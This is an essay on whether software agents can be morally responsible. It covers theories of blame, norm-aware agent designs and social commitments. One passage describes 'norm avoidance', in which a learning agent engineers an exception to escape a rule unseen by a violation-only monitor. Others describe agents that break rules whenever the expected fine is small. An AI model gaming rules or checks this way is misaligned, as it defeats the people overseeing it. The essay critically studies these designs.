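# Can Artificial Agents Be Morally Responsible?

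## What it means to hold an agent responsible

Moral responsibility is the relation between an agent and its conduct that makes praise or blame for that conduct fitting. People generally ascribe it to normal adults and withhold it from very young children, animals and machines. Machines have become a harder case because some programs now represent obligations, permissions and prohibitions explicitly and weigh them before acting, and some make promises to people and to other programs. Philosophers disagree about whether such a program could itself be morally responsible for what it does, or whether responsibility always lies with the people who build, sell and use it.

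Part of the trouble is that "responsible" has several meanings. Suppose an office uses an assistant program to run its calendar. On Monday an employee, Dana, asks for the large meeting room on Thursday at ten, when a client is due. The program replies that it will book the room, and then never does. On Thursday another team is sitting there, Dana takes the client to a noisy café, and the client signs with a competitor. (Whether the program's reply was a real promise is a further matter. Dana, at any rate, relied on it.)

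The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated four senses of responsibility, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* applies them to computers. The simplest is causal responsibility. The client would have had a room if the program had sent the booking request, so its failure to send one helps to explain the loss. Role responsibility concerns the duties that come with a position. Booking rooms is the program's job in a loose sense, but Hart meant a person's social role, and on that reading the duty falls to whoever runs the office and chose to rely on the program. Legal responsibility, which Hart called liability, concerns who must pay. It typically requires fault, meaning that someone intentionally or negligently made the harm inappropriately likely. Under strict liability, though, a seller can owe compensation without proof of fault, so the software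 firm might have to pay even if nobody there did anything wrong.

Hart's remaining sense, capacity responsibility, is the ability to understand what the relevant norms require, reason about what to do in light of them, and control one's conduct accordingly. It comes closest to the moral question of whether Dana could fittingly blame the program itself. That question can't be settled by appeal to the other senses. A young child can cause a disaster without being morally responsible for it. So can an adult who, in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, flips a switch with no reason to expect the explosion that follows.

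### Agents, moral agents and moral patients

Before asking whether the program is to blame, one has to ask whether it acts at all. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets three conditions for being an intentional agent:

- Representational states, or beliefs in a broad sense: the agent keeps some record of how the world is.
- Motivational states, or goals in a broad sense: some outcomes count for it as ones to bring about.
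- The capacity to act on the two together, by doing what its beliefs indicate will serve its goals.

List gives the example of a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to get some. The office assistant has a record of which rooms are free, a list of open tasks and a connection to the reservation system, so it has at least a candidate for each condition. List allows that some simple systems may be better described as advanced tools than as agents. He also discusses a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, under which an entity is an intentional agent if treating it as one is a good way to predict what it does. A volcano fails this test because we can predict its behavior better with physics.

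This bar is low because it has to cover animals and organisations as well as people. A two-year-old who sees a biscuit in her brother's hand, wants it and grabs it meets all three conditions. So does a dog that then takes the biscuit from her. Yet few people would call either of them blameworthy. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, say that toddlers and many animals are minimal agents, but that it is at least an open question whether they meet the conditions for blame. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, holds that toddlers are agents but not moral agents because they lack moral concepts. To have such concepts, she suggests, an agent must at least be able to tell a moral norm, such as "don't hit", from a merely conventional one, such as "don't eat with your fingers". The girl does not yet understand that the biscuit being her brother's is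 a reason not to take it, so she cannot be said to have disregarded that reason.

A moral agent is an entity that can act for moral reasons and that others can hold responsible for its acts. Semler finds that writers also use the term more narrowly, for having moral duties, for being open to praise and blame, or for acting competently in moral matters, and warns that an entity may meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. A moral patient is an entity that others can wrong. A toddler, for example, is a moral patient but not a moral agent. The two definitions also allow the reverse, an entity that can wrong others but that nobody can wrong, and some philosophers suspect that a sophisticated machine would be such an entity.

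### Knowledge and control

Even a full moral agent is not responsible for everything it causes. On the usual account, the agent must also meet two conditions, one on what it knew and one on what it controlled.

The knowledge condition requires that the agent knew what it was doing and what the likely consequences were, or at least that it could and should have known. If the reservation system had sent back a false confirmation, a human assistant in the program's place would have a good excuse. But if the assistant had ignored a week of warnings about false confirmations, that excuse would not hold. The philosopher Holly Smith proposes that ignorance does not excuse when it results from an earlier, culpable failure to find out. Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman go further, holding that all blameworthy ignorance must trace back to a wrong the agent knowingly committed. Many wrongdoers seem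 never to have knowingly done wrong, so this view could excuse a great many people.

When a software agent causes harm, the search for an earlier fault tends to lead away from the agent and toward its designers, because what the assistant fails to check usually depends on what they had it check. If the designers could not have foreseen the problem either, the result looks like a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone seems to be to blame although no person meets the conditions for blame.

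The debate about control is older. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature together fix every event, including human choices. Many philosophers have concluded that nobody could then be responsible, because nobody could ever have done otherwise. An argument from determinism alone applies to people as well as machines. If it excuses a program because its code and inputs fixed what it did, it also excuses Dana in a deterministic world.

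Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible for an act even if he could not have done otherwise. In his example, Jones is considering a certain act. Black wants Jones to perform it and will interfere with his deliberation if he shows signs of deciding against it. Jones decides on the act on his own, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Critics reply that the example either assumes determinism, and so begs the question, or leaves Jones an alternative.

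John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza built the most influential account of control on Frankfurt's example. In their view, responsibility requires "guidance control", which an agent has when the process that produces the act is the agent's own and is responsive to reasons. Reasons-responsiveness is the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ. A person under hypnosis lacks it, since they would behave the same way whatever the reasons. Jones is a harder case, because Black was ready to intervene, so Jones too would have done the same thing whatever the reasons. Fischer and Ravizza therefore assess the process rather than the person. Without Black's interference, Jones's ordinary deliberation could have responded to a good reason for refusing.

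Fischer and Ravizza require the process to respond to reasons in an understandable pattern. An agent that accepts one reason as sufficient must also accept a stronger one, and some of the reasons must be moral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the requirement for moral reasons is there to rule out non-moral agents. A stricter standard that required a response to every good reason would excuse all weakness of will, and nobody would meet it.

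We can apply the same test to the office assistant by varying the case. Suppose it dropped Dana's booking because a director wanted the room. We can ask whether it would have kept the booking if Dana had written that the client used a wheelchair and no other room had a ramp, and whether it would have given up the room to paramedics. A program that yields to a director's whim but not to a medical emergency responds to something, but its pattern of responses doesn't show any grasp of how reasons compare.

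### Resentment, excuses and exemptions

Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, thought that philosophers arguing over determinism had lost sight of what people do when they hold one another responsible. He began instead with ordinary feelings such as resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt, which he called reactive attitudes. Guilt is commonly treated as the version that people direct at themselves. Strawson observed that if someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt just as much as if he does it out of contempt, but only the contempt calls for real resentment. The difference lies in the quality of the other person's will, meaning the good will, ill will or indifference that the act shows. The reactive attitudes rest on a demand that others show us some degree of goodwill or regard.

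Strawson described two kinds of plea that can soften resentment. Pleas such as "He didn't know" and "He was pushed" give the injured party reason to see the injury differently while still regarding the person as fully responsible in general. With a plea such as "He's only a child", the reason is that the ordinary demand for goodwill makes no sense for that person. Gary Watson later called the first kind excuses and the second exemptions. Strawson wrote that people tend to take an "objective attitude" towards an exempt person and think in terms of managing, treating or training them.

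The same distinction applies to the meeting room. Saying "The server was down" offers an excuse for the program, while saying "It's only a program" claims an exemption. Anyone who accepts the exemption will file a bug report but won't resent the program. Strawson was writing about human beings, and his examples do not settle whether every program must be exempt. They do show that the dispute is about whether anything in the program's conduct could count as goodwill or indifference towards Dana.

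### Three senses of moral responsibility

Moral responsibility may have more than one sense. Watson (1996) distinguished attributability from accountability, and Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued for answerability as a further sense. An act is attributable to an agent when it expresses something about the agent, such as its character or values. An agent is answerable for an act when others can ask the agent for its reasons and expect a justification, and accountable when others can fittingly blame or sanction it. Accountability raises questions of fairness that attributability does not, because it exposes the agent to demands and unwelcome treatment.

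Susan Wolf's fictional JoJo shows how someone can be responsible in one sense but perhaps not in another. JoJo is the son of a sadistic dictator, grows up to rule the same way, and wholeheartedly imprisons and tortures his subjects. His cruelty is clearly attributable to him because it flows from values he endorses. Wolf nevertheless argues that it may be unfair to hold him responsible in the deeper sense, because his upbringing left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. Attributionists disagree, holding that JoJo is blameworthy simply because the cruelty reflects his own judgments. Psychopaths raise the same issue in real life. According to *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, they are clearly responsible in the sense of attributability, which leaves accountability as a separate question.

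Shoemaker argues that attributability is distinct from answerability because some feelings persist against a person's judgment. A mother may go on caring for her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Her care reveals who she is, but asking her to justify it seems pointless. Smith (2012) replies in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She points out that a woman who gave the same son up for adoption at birth would probably not feel this care, which suggests that the mother's care does rest on reasons, which lie in their shared history. Smith concedes that she sees no way to settle such cases by argument.

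Smith's account of what answerability demands is the most useful part of the exchange for software. "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for an explanation, not a justification, because a person's height does not reflect any judgment of theirs. If Dana asks why the room went unbooked and the program returns an error log, she has only an explanation. A fluent paragraph about competing priorities would sound more like a justification, but on Smith's account the program would be answerable only if the failure reflected its own assessment of reasons. The ability to produce explanations on request is therefore weak evidence of answerability.

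### Being blameworthy and being worth blaming

Arguments about machines easily blur the distinction between whether an agent is blameworthy and whether it makes sense to blame it. Blameworthiness depends on the agent and what it did, while whether blame makes sense also depends on who is blaming and what the blame achieves. Altehenger and Menges insist that either can hold without the other. For example, a colleague who forgets her own bookings every week may lack the standing to reproach a human assistant for forgetting one, even if the assistant is blameworthy. Conversely, parents sometimes blame small children because it helps them learn, without thinking the children fully deserve it.

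Blame can also change future behaviour, open a conversation about what went wrong, register a protest, signal the blamer's own commitments, or mark a change in a relationship. Altehenger and Menges argue that it can serve some of these functions even when the target understands nothing, as when pedestrians protest against a self-driving car that puts speed before their safety. They infer that people have some reason to blame AI systems, though other considerations may outweigh it. That may well be right, but it is no evidence that the car is blameworthy. Critics of purely forward-looking theories of responsibility have long made a similar point, noting that blaming someone known to be innocent could also, in exceptional cases, do some good.

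There are four competing views on whether a machine could be blameworthy in its own right. One is that only a conscious being, one whose states feel like something to it, can be morally responsible. Another is that a machine can't be responsible because its goals and dispositions come from its makers, so its acts are not truly its own. Semler and other defenders of a capacity view argue that an agent has what responsibility requires if it can grasp moral concepts and respond to moral reasons, even if it feels nothing. Those who follow Strawson start from human practices and hold that the answer depends on whether a machine can take part in the social life in which people make demands, answer them and blame one another.

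## How software reasons about obligations, permissions and prohibitions

The assistant that let Dana down may have contained no rule about bookings. Most programs behave acceptably because their programmers never gave them an unacceptable option. A norm-aware agent instead stores norms as data, checks which of them apply to it, and considers them when deciding what to do, including whether to break one. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) sets much the same standard for a norm-capable agent, which should identify the relevant norms, detect violations, and decide whether to comply by considering the consequences. Most designs for norm-aware agents come from research on multi-agent systems, in which programs with different owners share an environment and no single designer controls them all.

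### Writing a norm for a program

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012), in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, write an obligation as a short record:

⟨c, O(i, o), d, s⟩

Under an obligation, written O, agent i must bring about o before deadline d if condition c holds, or else suffer sanction s. In academic peer review, for example, once a conference is collecting reviews and has assigned a paper to a reviewer (c), that reviewer (i) must return the review (o) before the conference notifies authors (d), or go on a blacklist (s). A prohibition has the same form, with F for "forbidden" in place of O. An agent is sanctioned once for missing an obligation, but every time it violates a prohibition.

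In this design, a separate program, which the researchers call the organisation, determines each agent's obligations so that the agent does not have to. The program monitors the environment, detects when the conditions for an agent's obligation are met, notifies the agent of what it must do, and penalises violations.

*Nu-BDI* (Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2012) has the agent do more of this work itself. Each norm has an activation condition and an expiration condition, and the agent checks both against its own beliefs. In the paper's flood-rescue scenario, a general rule forbids evacuating people into an unsafe area. The agent turns this rule into a specific prohibition for each area it believes is unsafe, and deletes the prohibition once it believes the area is safe. An agent that is wrong about whether an area is safe will therefore also be wrong about whether it may evacuate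 people there.

*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) notes that both notations are much stricter than the natural-language principles that guide agents built on language models. Neither notation has a field for the reason behind a norm, so the record includes the blacklist but doesn't mention the authors waiting for a decision.

### How obligation, permission and prohibition are related

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with what agents must and may do. Georg Henrik von Wright launched its modern form in 1951. The standard version takes obligation as basic and defines the other two notions from it. Let p stand for "the van enters the zone", and let ¬ mean "not":

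- Prohibition: F p means O ¬p. To forbid the van to enter is to oblige it to stay out.
- Permission: P p means ¬O ¬p. The van may enter if it has no obligation to stay out.
- Consistency: O p implies P p. Whatever the van must do, it may do.

O p ("it is obligatory that p") does not imply p. For example, "the van must stay out of the zone" and "the van is in the zone" can both be true, and a program that can represent both can represent a violation. Necessity is different, because whatever is necessarily true is true.

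The consistency principle causes trouble in practice because it rules out conflicting obligations, and organisations create those all the time. Dignum, Morley and colleagues (2000), in *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents*, deal with this by labelling each obligation with the party to whom the agent owes it and the organisation that enforces it. An agent's obligations to Bill must be consistent with one another, but they may conflict with its obligations to Chris. (A social commitment, the kind of obligation that a promise usually creates, needs a label of this sort for its creditor.)

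The van can be permitted to enter a zone either because nobody has forbidden it or because someone has expressly allowed it, and an express permission can make an exception to a ban. In the system described in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026), the order of the instructions matters. If a household robot is given the instruction "Stay out of the kitchen" and later "Fetch the tray from the kitchen at noon", the errand becomes an exception to the ban. If it is given them in the opposite order, the ban cancels the errand.

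Exceptions also create loopholes. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes "norm avoidance", in which a learning agent deliberately brings about an exception so that a norm no longer applies to it. For example, if vans carrying medicine may enter the zone, an agent might learn to keep a box of aspirin on board. A monitor that checked only for violations would miss this, because the agent would never break the rule.

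### Filters and deliberation

The simplest way to make a program obey a norm is to remove the forbidden acts from its options. Two robots that meet in a corridor won't collide if each can only pass on the right. In the 1990s, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed building such "social laws" into robots. A robot built this way follows the rule without representing it and never has to decide whether to obey.

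Dignum and colleagues reject this "simple filter" for socially capable agents because they want obedience to be a decision the agent has reasons for. They also object on practical grounds that hardwired norms become obsolete as circumstances change, and that agents meet other agents that follow different norms. Norms also conflict. A member of a university department may have a norm to attend the weekly seminar and an obligation to make a telephone call at the same hour, and a filter that enforced both would leave no permitted action. An agent should also break even a sensible rule such as "don't delete files" when the file contains a virus.

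A filter's great advantage is that its designer can guarantee the result, which may matter more than flexibility for a norm that should have no exceptions. But the designer must then state the norm exactly and foresee every case in which following it would do harm.

### One decision cycle

Most norm-aware agents extend the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which grew out of the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on practical reasoning. Like any intentional agent, a BDI agent has beliefs and desires (or goals). It also has intentions, which are the plans it has committed to. It usually picks these plans from a library that a programmer wrote in advance. Each plan specifies the event that triggers it and the circumstances in which it applies.

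In the flood scenario, Nu-BDI's cycle goes roughly as follows:

1. A report arrives that flooding in area 2, which contains high-risk buildings, has reached a medium level. The agent updates its beliefs.
2. It updates its norms. It believes that areas 3 and 6 are unsafe, so it now has prohibitions on evacuating anyone into them. Because area 2 is unsafe, it also has an obligation to reroute traffic through zone 3, 4 or 5.
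3. It finds a plan that fits: isolate area 2, evacuate everyone to some area Y, and send traffic through some zone Z.
4. It attaches the norms to the steps of the plan. Y must not be 3 or 6, and Z must lie between 3 and 5.
5. It compares the ways of filling in Y and Z. Each earns a score for what it achieves, minus a penalty for any norm it breaks, and the agent adopts the one with the highest score.
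6. It carries out the next step and starts again.

Meneguzzi and colleagues first describe a version of the fifth step in which the agent takes the first plan that breaks no norm. They find this inadequate because some tasks can't be done without breaking one. If water has cut off every safe area, an agent that only looks for compliant plans will leave people where they are. The scoring version can move them to area 3 if the benefit outweighs the penalty.

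N-2APL, the programming language that Alechina and colleagues designed, handles the choice with rankings instead of scores. It turns each obligation into a goal whose priority depends on how important it is for the agent to avoid the sanction. The agent goes through its possible plans from the highest priority to the lowest, and schedules each plan it can finish on time without displacing more important work or breaking a prohibition that ranks above the plan. A reviewer with a family emergency will therefore miss the review deadline if the emergency ranks higher than staying off the blacklist. A "social" agent ranks all its obligations above its own goals, and a "selfish" agent does the reverse.

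The agent does not add these rankings together, so no number of minor goals can outweigh one major goal. Alechina and colleagues chose this approach for computational reasons. They prove that finding the best possible schedule is as hard as the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. No known method solves every large case of that problem quickly. With rankings, the agent can quickly find a good schedule, though not necessarily the best one. The way an agent weighs its duties may therefore reflect what a computer can calculate in time as much as any view about ethics.

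Dignum and colleagues add a step in which the agent considers duties that its own decision would create. In their example, an agent called Al owes one task to its boss, Bob, and another to a co-worker, Chris, but cannot do both. Another norm requires Al to tell anyone whose task it does not intend to do. In a simple cycle, Al would drop Chris's task and only then discover the duty to tell him, perhaps when it could no longer reach him. The extra step makes Al consider "do Bob's task and tell Chris" as one option from the start. With such a step, the assistant in Dana's office might still have given up the room, but Dana would have known by Monday evening.

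### When a norm works only as a price

Dignum and colleagues also describe a utilitarian rule under which an agent complies when the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the punishment, is greater than what it would lose by complying.

A delivery agent gains 8 points by taking a short cut through a forbidden zone, compared with driving around it. The fine for entering is 10, and the chance of detection is 50%. The expected fine is 0.5 × 10 = 5, which leaves an expected gain of 8 − 5 = 3, so the agent enters. If the city raises the fine to 20, the expected fine becomes 10 and the short cut loses 2 points on average. The agent now drives around. In general it enters whenever

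gain > chance of detection × fine

which at a 50% chance of detection means whenever the fine is below 16.

| Charge for entering | Chance of paying | Expected cost | Expected result | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 10 | 50% | 5 | +3 | Enter |
| Fine of 20 | 50% | 10 | −2 | Drive around |
| Fine of 20 | 30% | 6 | +2 | Enter |
| Toll of 5 | 100% | 5 | +3 | Enter |

The last row shows that this agent does not distinguish the price of doing something allowed, such as a toll, from a punishment for doing something forbidden, such as a fine. It treats a toll of 5 the same as an even chance of a fine of 10. Its records may contain the word "forbidden", but the word affects its choice only through the number attached to it. Its choice would be the same whether the city closed the zone to reduce noise or because children play there.

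Neither N-2APL nor Nu-BDI uses exactly this formula. An N-2APL agent does not consider the chance of detection. It stays out if avoiding the fine ranks above the fast delivery, and goes in if the delivery ranks higher. But Alechina and colleagues note in a footnote that the agent still obeys norms only to avoid sanctions, and need not prefer the outcome that the obligation calls for. So the agent drops a review once it is too late to prevent the blacklisting, whereas a conscientious human reviewer would apologise and send it anyway.

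Dignum and colleagues suggest that a decent society has a norm that people should meet their obligations where they reasonably can, so fear of punishment is not usually the only reason to do so. They use "norm" here more narrowly, for standards that carry no direct penalty. For example, an office has a norm of starting at nine if that is the accepted standard, which people keep to even in the school holidays, but not if everyone starts then just because they have dropped their children at school.

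One could give the delivery agent such a motive by adding 4 points for obeying the law as such. With the original fine of 10, the short cut would then be worth 8 − 5 − 4 = −1, and the agent would stay out of the zone. Some designers similarly add simulated guilt or shame to the penalty for a violation. This is an improvement, since the agent now has some reason to comply when nobody is watching. But a large enough gain can outweigh a fixed bonus, just as it can outweigh a fine. If the short cut gained the agent 10 points, the van would enter the zone again. The agent would also get the same 4 points for obeying a trivial rule as for obeying one that protects children.

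### Justified deviation

People sometimes ought to break a rule, and the size of the sanction is a poor guide to when. Singh and Singh (2023), in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, argue that the sanction should depend on whether the violation was legitimate, and that designers get this backwards when they use the size of the sanction to decide legitimacy.

Their criteria come from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Suppose a self-driving car crosses into the oncoming lane and explains that it was avoiding a collision. One can ask whether a collision was about to happen (objective validity), whether the car believed that one was (subjective validity), and whether it was wise to risk a head-on crash to avoid a minor one (practical validity). A defensible violation should pass all three tests.

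Singh and Singh use court cases as evidence of how people apply such standards when a lot is at stake. In *Ploof v. Putnam*, decided in Vermont in 1910, a man caught in a storm with his family tied his boat to a stranger's dock. The owner's employee untied it, and the family was hurt. The court held that necessity justified the trespass. The reason for a violation can matter more than the act. Singh and Singh also imagine a volunteer who helps a poor client with a loan application and overstates the client's income. If the volunteer lies to get the client an expensive house, the client may end up with a debt they can't repay. If the purpose is to offset the bank's bias against minorities, Singh and Singh think the same lie may pass all three tests. Not everyone will agree, and a program that applied these tests would need a way to settle such disagreements. Singh and Singh offer critical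 questions for an agent to answer and suggest asking a person in difficult cases.

*PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) builds a related idea into language-model agents that move around a simulated town. Before breaking a traffic rule, an agent scores the situation from 1 to 100 on the risk of getting caught, what others are doing, what others expect, the benefit of a violation, and its legitimacy. The legitimacy score depends on whether obeying would cause real harm, whether the violation is as small as possible, and whether a lawful alternative would work equally well. If this score falls below a threshold, the agent must comply, however large the benefit or small the risk. In one illustration, the legitimacy score for crossing on red is 78 while a fire is spreading and 18 at the same junction the next day. Agents fleeing the fire cross on red but do not take an unattended bicycle.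 When the researchers removed the legitimacy check, the agents made mistakes much like those of agents without PAVE.

A legitimacy check would change the delivery agent's behaviour more than any fine. Saving time is not a necessity and a lawful route exists, so the van would stay out even if there were no chance of detection. It might go in if the only other road were on fire. However, PAVE's check is only an instruction in a prompt, so it depends on the language model to follow it and to score legitimacy sensibly. The threshold also depends on each agent's fictional personality and is lower for risk-takers. That makes sense for simulating people, but being reckless doesn't make a violation easier to justify. The human evaluators rated whether the behaviour was plausible, not whether it was right.

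*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) discusses machines that refuse their users' instructions. In one case, a passenger tells a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn and points out that the street is empty and has no cameras. The taxi refuses because the turn would be illegal even with nobody watching, whereas the delivery agent would make the turn if it had no chance of being detected.

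Slavkovik and colleagues argue that a machine that refuses on such grounds should be able to cite the norm and the reason it exists. They would still let the passenger overrule the taxi if the passenger understands that the turn breaks a norm and accepts liability, but not if this would endanger bystanders, who have not agreed to the risk. They allow it in the taxi case because they see machines primarily as tools that extend a person's will, so liability stays with a human even when the machine can argue with its user about right and wrong.

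### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor gives a widely used classification of machines by their relation to ethics. A machine he calls an "ethical agent" need not be a moral agent.

| Class | Defining feature | Moor's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical-impact agent | Its actions have ethical consequences, intended or not | A digital watch that helps its owner be on time; robot camel jockeys that replace child riders |
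| Implicit ethical agent | Its design has safety or other ethical considerations built in | Cash machines; aircraft collision warnings |
| Explicit ethical agent | It processes ethical information, judges what to do and resolves conflicts between principles | Isaac Asimov's fictional robots |
| Full ethical agent | It also has consciousness, intentionality and free will | Normal adult humans |

A delivery van with no rules about where it may drive is still an ethical-impact agent, because it can run someone over. The corridor robots that can only pass on the right are implicit ethical agents. None of the designs described here is meant to achieve full ethical agency, which Moor thought unlikely in the foreseeable future.

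Researchers disagree about whether an agent that calculates penalties is an explicit ethical agent. It represents norms and weighs them, which suggests that it is. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, summarises Moor's classes and gives the use of formal methods to estimate utility as an example of explicit agency. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, consider a machine only implicitly ethical if it receives a table of numbers and picks the action with the highest total, even if the numbers stand for something morally important. They compare it to a calculator, which one could describe as maximising the value of correct arithmetic.

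Dyrkolbotn and colleagues propose a test that an outside observer can apply. An agent is explicitly ethical in a situation if a theory of which actions are ethical predicts its behaviour better than any rival theory, and if nobody can guarantee that it will always choose an ethical action. The delivery agent fails the first part because the formula about fines best predicts what it does. The second part is harder to accept because it makes unpredictability a condition of ethical agency, yet a person whose friends can be certain of her honesty seems no less of an ethical agent.

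They connect the distinction to blame. If an implicitly ethical floor-cleaning robot pushes a toddler down the stairs, the robot is defective or someone misused it, and the blame, if any, goes to people. If the robot can reason about such dangers and the best theory of its behaviour is that it avoids them, we can at least begin to ask whether the robot itself is to blame.

### What norm-awareness contributes to responsibility

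Norm-awareness supplies part of what responsibility requires. Unlike a corridor robot, a norm-aware agent can represent what it must not do. It can also foresee some violations, because it compares the expected effects of its plans with the norms in force. This foresight bears on the knowledge condition, but it is narrow. In *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, the longer account of Nu-BDI by Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), the agent assumes that its actions always succeed and considers only their intended effects. It can foresee that an evacuation will take people into a forbidden area, but not that a bridge might collapse on the way.

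The delivery agent can also choose otherwise, in one ordinary sense, because both routes are available to it and it would have taken the lawful one if the fine had been 20. A filter would not allow it this choice. Having the choice makes the agent somewhat responsive to reasons.

Fischer and Ravizza's account of control requires that some of those reasons be moral. A human courier who made the same calculation about the fine would not be excused because he treated the law as a price. If children play in the zone, people would resent his indifference to them. Suppose instead that the city had closed the zone only to reduce noise, and that he later learns children play there, while the fine and the patrols stay the same. He might change his route, and people blame him partly because they think he could. The delivery agent as described would not change its route, because its calculation has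 no input for facts about children. An agent with a legitimacy check might respond, which makes it a better candidate for moral responsibility, but its response would depend on whether the check tracked the danger to the children or only the wording of the agent's instructions.

Even a more sophisticated design leaves open whether the agent is committed to its norms and where its priorities come from. An agent may take account of a norm without holding it as binding on itself. A normative commitment of that kind includes a readiness to criticise oneself for failing, and the N-2APL reviewer that abandons its late review shows no sign of that readiness. In N-2APL the programmer also ranks the goals and sanctions, and the ranking stays fixed while the program runs. The agent can decide to break a norm because something else ranks higher, but it can't reconsider the ranking.

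## Promises and commitments made by software agents

The norms discussed so far mostly came from someone other than the agent, such as a programmer, a city or a user. With a promise, the promiser creates the duty and owes it to someone in particular. If the assistant's reply on Monday was a promise, the assistant owed a room to Dana and not to the office in general. Computer scientists call a duty of this kind a commitment, but the word has three meanings that are easy to confuse:

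- Persistence: an agent is committed to a plan of its own if it does not drop the plan without good cause.
- Social commitment: one agent, the debtor, owes something to another, the creditor.
- Normative commitment: an agent holds a norm as binding on itself.

In *A Hybrid View of Commitment*, Alonso (2024) notes that philosophers of action usually connect commitment with intention, while moral philosophers connect it with endorsing a norm. An agent can be committed in one sense but not the other. For example, an assistant might keep trying to book a room without having promised it to anyone, or promise Dana a room without ever adopting the booking as a goal.

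### Sticking to a goal

Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* gave one of the earliest and best-known formal accounts of persistence, based on the idea of a persistent goal. An agent with a persistent goal believes that the outcome it wants has not yet come about, and it keeps the goal until it believes either that the outcome has come about or that it never will. For example, an assistant with a persistent goal of booking the large room would try again if the reservation system timed out. It would stop once it believed that it had the room or could never get it.

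*Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) points out that Cohen and Levesque do not analyse the other reasons an agent might have for giving up a goal. With promises, an especially important reason is release by the person to whom the promise was made. Dana might say, for example, that the client has cancelled and she no longer needs the room. Persistence also involves only the agent, so an assistant that abandoned a private goal halfway would be unreliable but would not have let anyone down.

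### Debtor, creditor and context

When research on multi-agent systems took off in the 1980s, many researchers tried to build commitments between agents out of shared beliefs and intentions. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi and the computer scientist Munindar Singh argued that this could not work, because no combination of mental states amounts to one agent owing something to another. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, writes a social commitment as

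C(x, y, G, p)

In C(x, y, G, p), the debtor x commits to the creditor y, within the group G, to bring about the condition p. Dana's booking would be C(assistant, Dana, office, large room booked for Thursday at ten). The group supplies the conventions that make "I'll book it" binding, and it settles disputes between the two.

In a later essay, *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh adds a triggering condition. Suppose the assistant promises to book the room once Dana has confirmed the agenda. When she confirms, the commitment becomes "detached", meaning the assistant now owes the booking outright. The assistant discharges the commitment by booking the room and violates it by never doing so.

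Singh lists six operations on commitments:

| Operation | Effect | Who can perform it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | Brings the commitment into being | The debtor | The assistant tells Dana that it will book the room |
| Discharge | Satisfies the commitment | Usually the debtor, by acting | The booking goes through |
| Cancel | Revokes it, subject to the group's policies | The debtor | The assistant tells Dana that it won't book the room after all |
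| Release | Lets the debtor off | The creditor or the group | Dana says she no longer needs the room |
| Delegate | Gives the commitment a new debtor | The new debtor or the group | A receptionist takes over the booking |
| Assign | Gives the commitment a new creditor | The creditor, if authorised, or the group | Dana passes the meeting, and her claim to the room, to a colleague |

A debtor can create or cancel a commitment by saying the right words in the right circumstances, but it usually can't discharge one that way; saying "I've booked the room," for example, doesn't book it.

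Release and cancellation both end a commitment early. If Dana releases the assistant, it has nothing to explain. If the assistant cancels, the office may hold that against it, depending on the reason. Singh gives the example of a merchant who cancels an order and refunds the customer because a tsunami has destroyed the factory. An online marketplace could reasonably excuse that merchant, but penalise one who cancelled because the goods would now sell for more.

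According to Singh, Castelfranchi thinks a commitment exists only once the creditor has accepted it, because otherwise a threat to harm someone would count as a commitment. Singh replies that a shop's offer already binds the shop while the customer is still thinking about it, and that the target of a threat can ignore it or release the person who made it. Castelfranchi also ties commitments much more closely than Singh does to the parties' beliefs and goals, and this disagreement matters more for machines than the one about acceptance.

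### Judged by what happens in the world

Singh holds that we should evaluate commitments "in the world, not in the mind of any agent". Suppose a trustworthy friend promises him a lift to the airport and never turns up. The friend did not mean to deceive him, so he must have forgotten or had an emergency. Singh says the friend still violated his commitment, and that we can tell this without knowing anything about the friend's state of mind.

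Companies make commitments that don't match their goals. An airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats is committed to every passenger, but it can't have the goal of getting all 120 on board. It violates nothing if 20 people miss the flight, and it pays compensation if all 120 show up. Two people can also have a commitment between them that neither takes seriously. Bianca might offer Alessia a camera only to stop her from buying one elsewhere, and Alessia might realize this. Bianca is still committed, and Alessia can complain if she accepts the offer and no camera arrives.

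Singh's reasons are largely practical. Programs that do business with one another often come from different companies, and Singh argues elsewhere that their beliefs and intentions "cannot be uniformly determined". An account based on messages and outcomes avoids that problem. Under such an account, software can also have social commitments before anyone has settled whether it has a mind. The office needs only a reservation system that people can check and a convention that the assistant's "I'll book it" counts as a commitment.

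The drawback is that we can infer little about blame from a violation. A friend who had an emergency and a friend who couldn't be bothered to get up have violated the same commitment, but only the second deserves resentment, because he showed indifference. Singh does not claim otherwise, and notes that obligations "carry a moral connotation that commitments lack".

### Who may release an agent's promise

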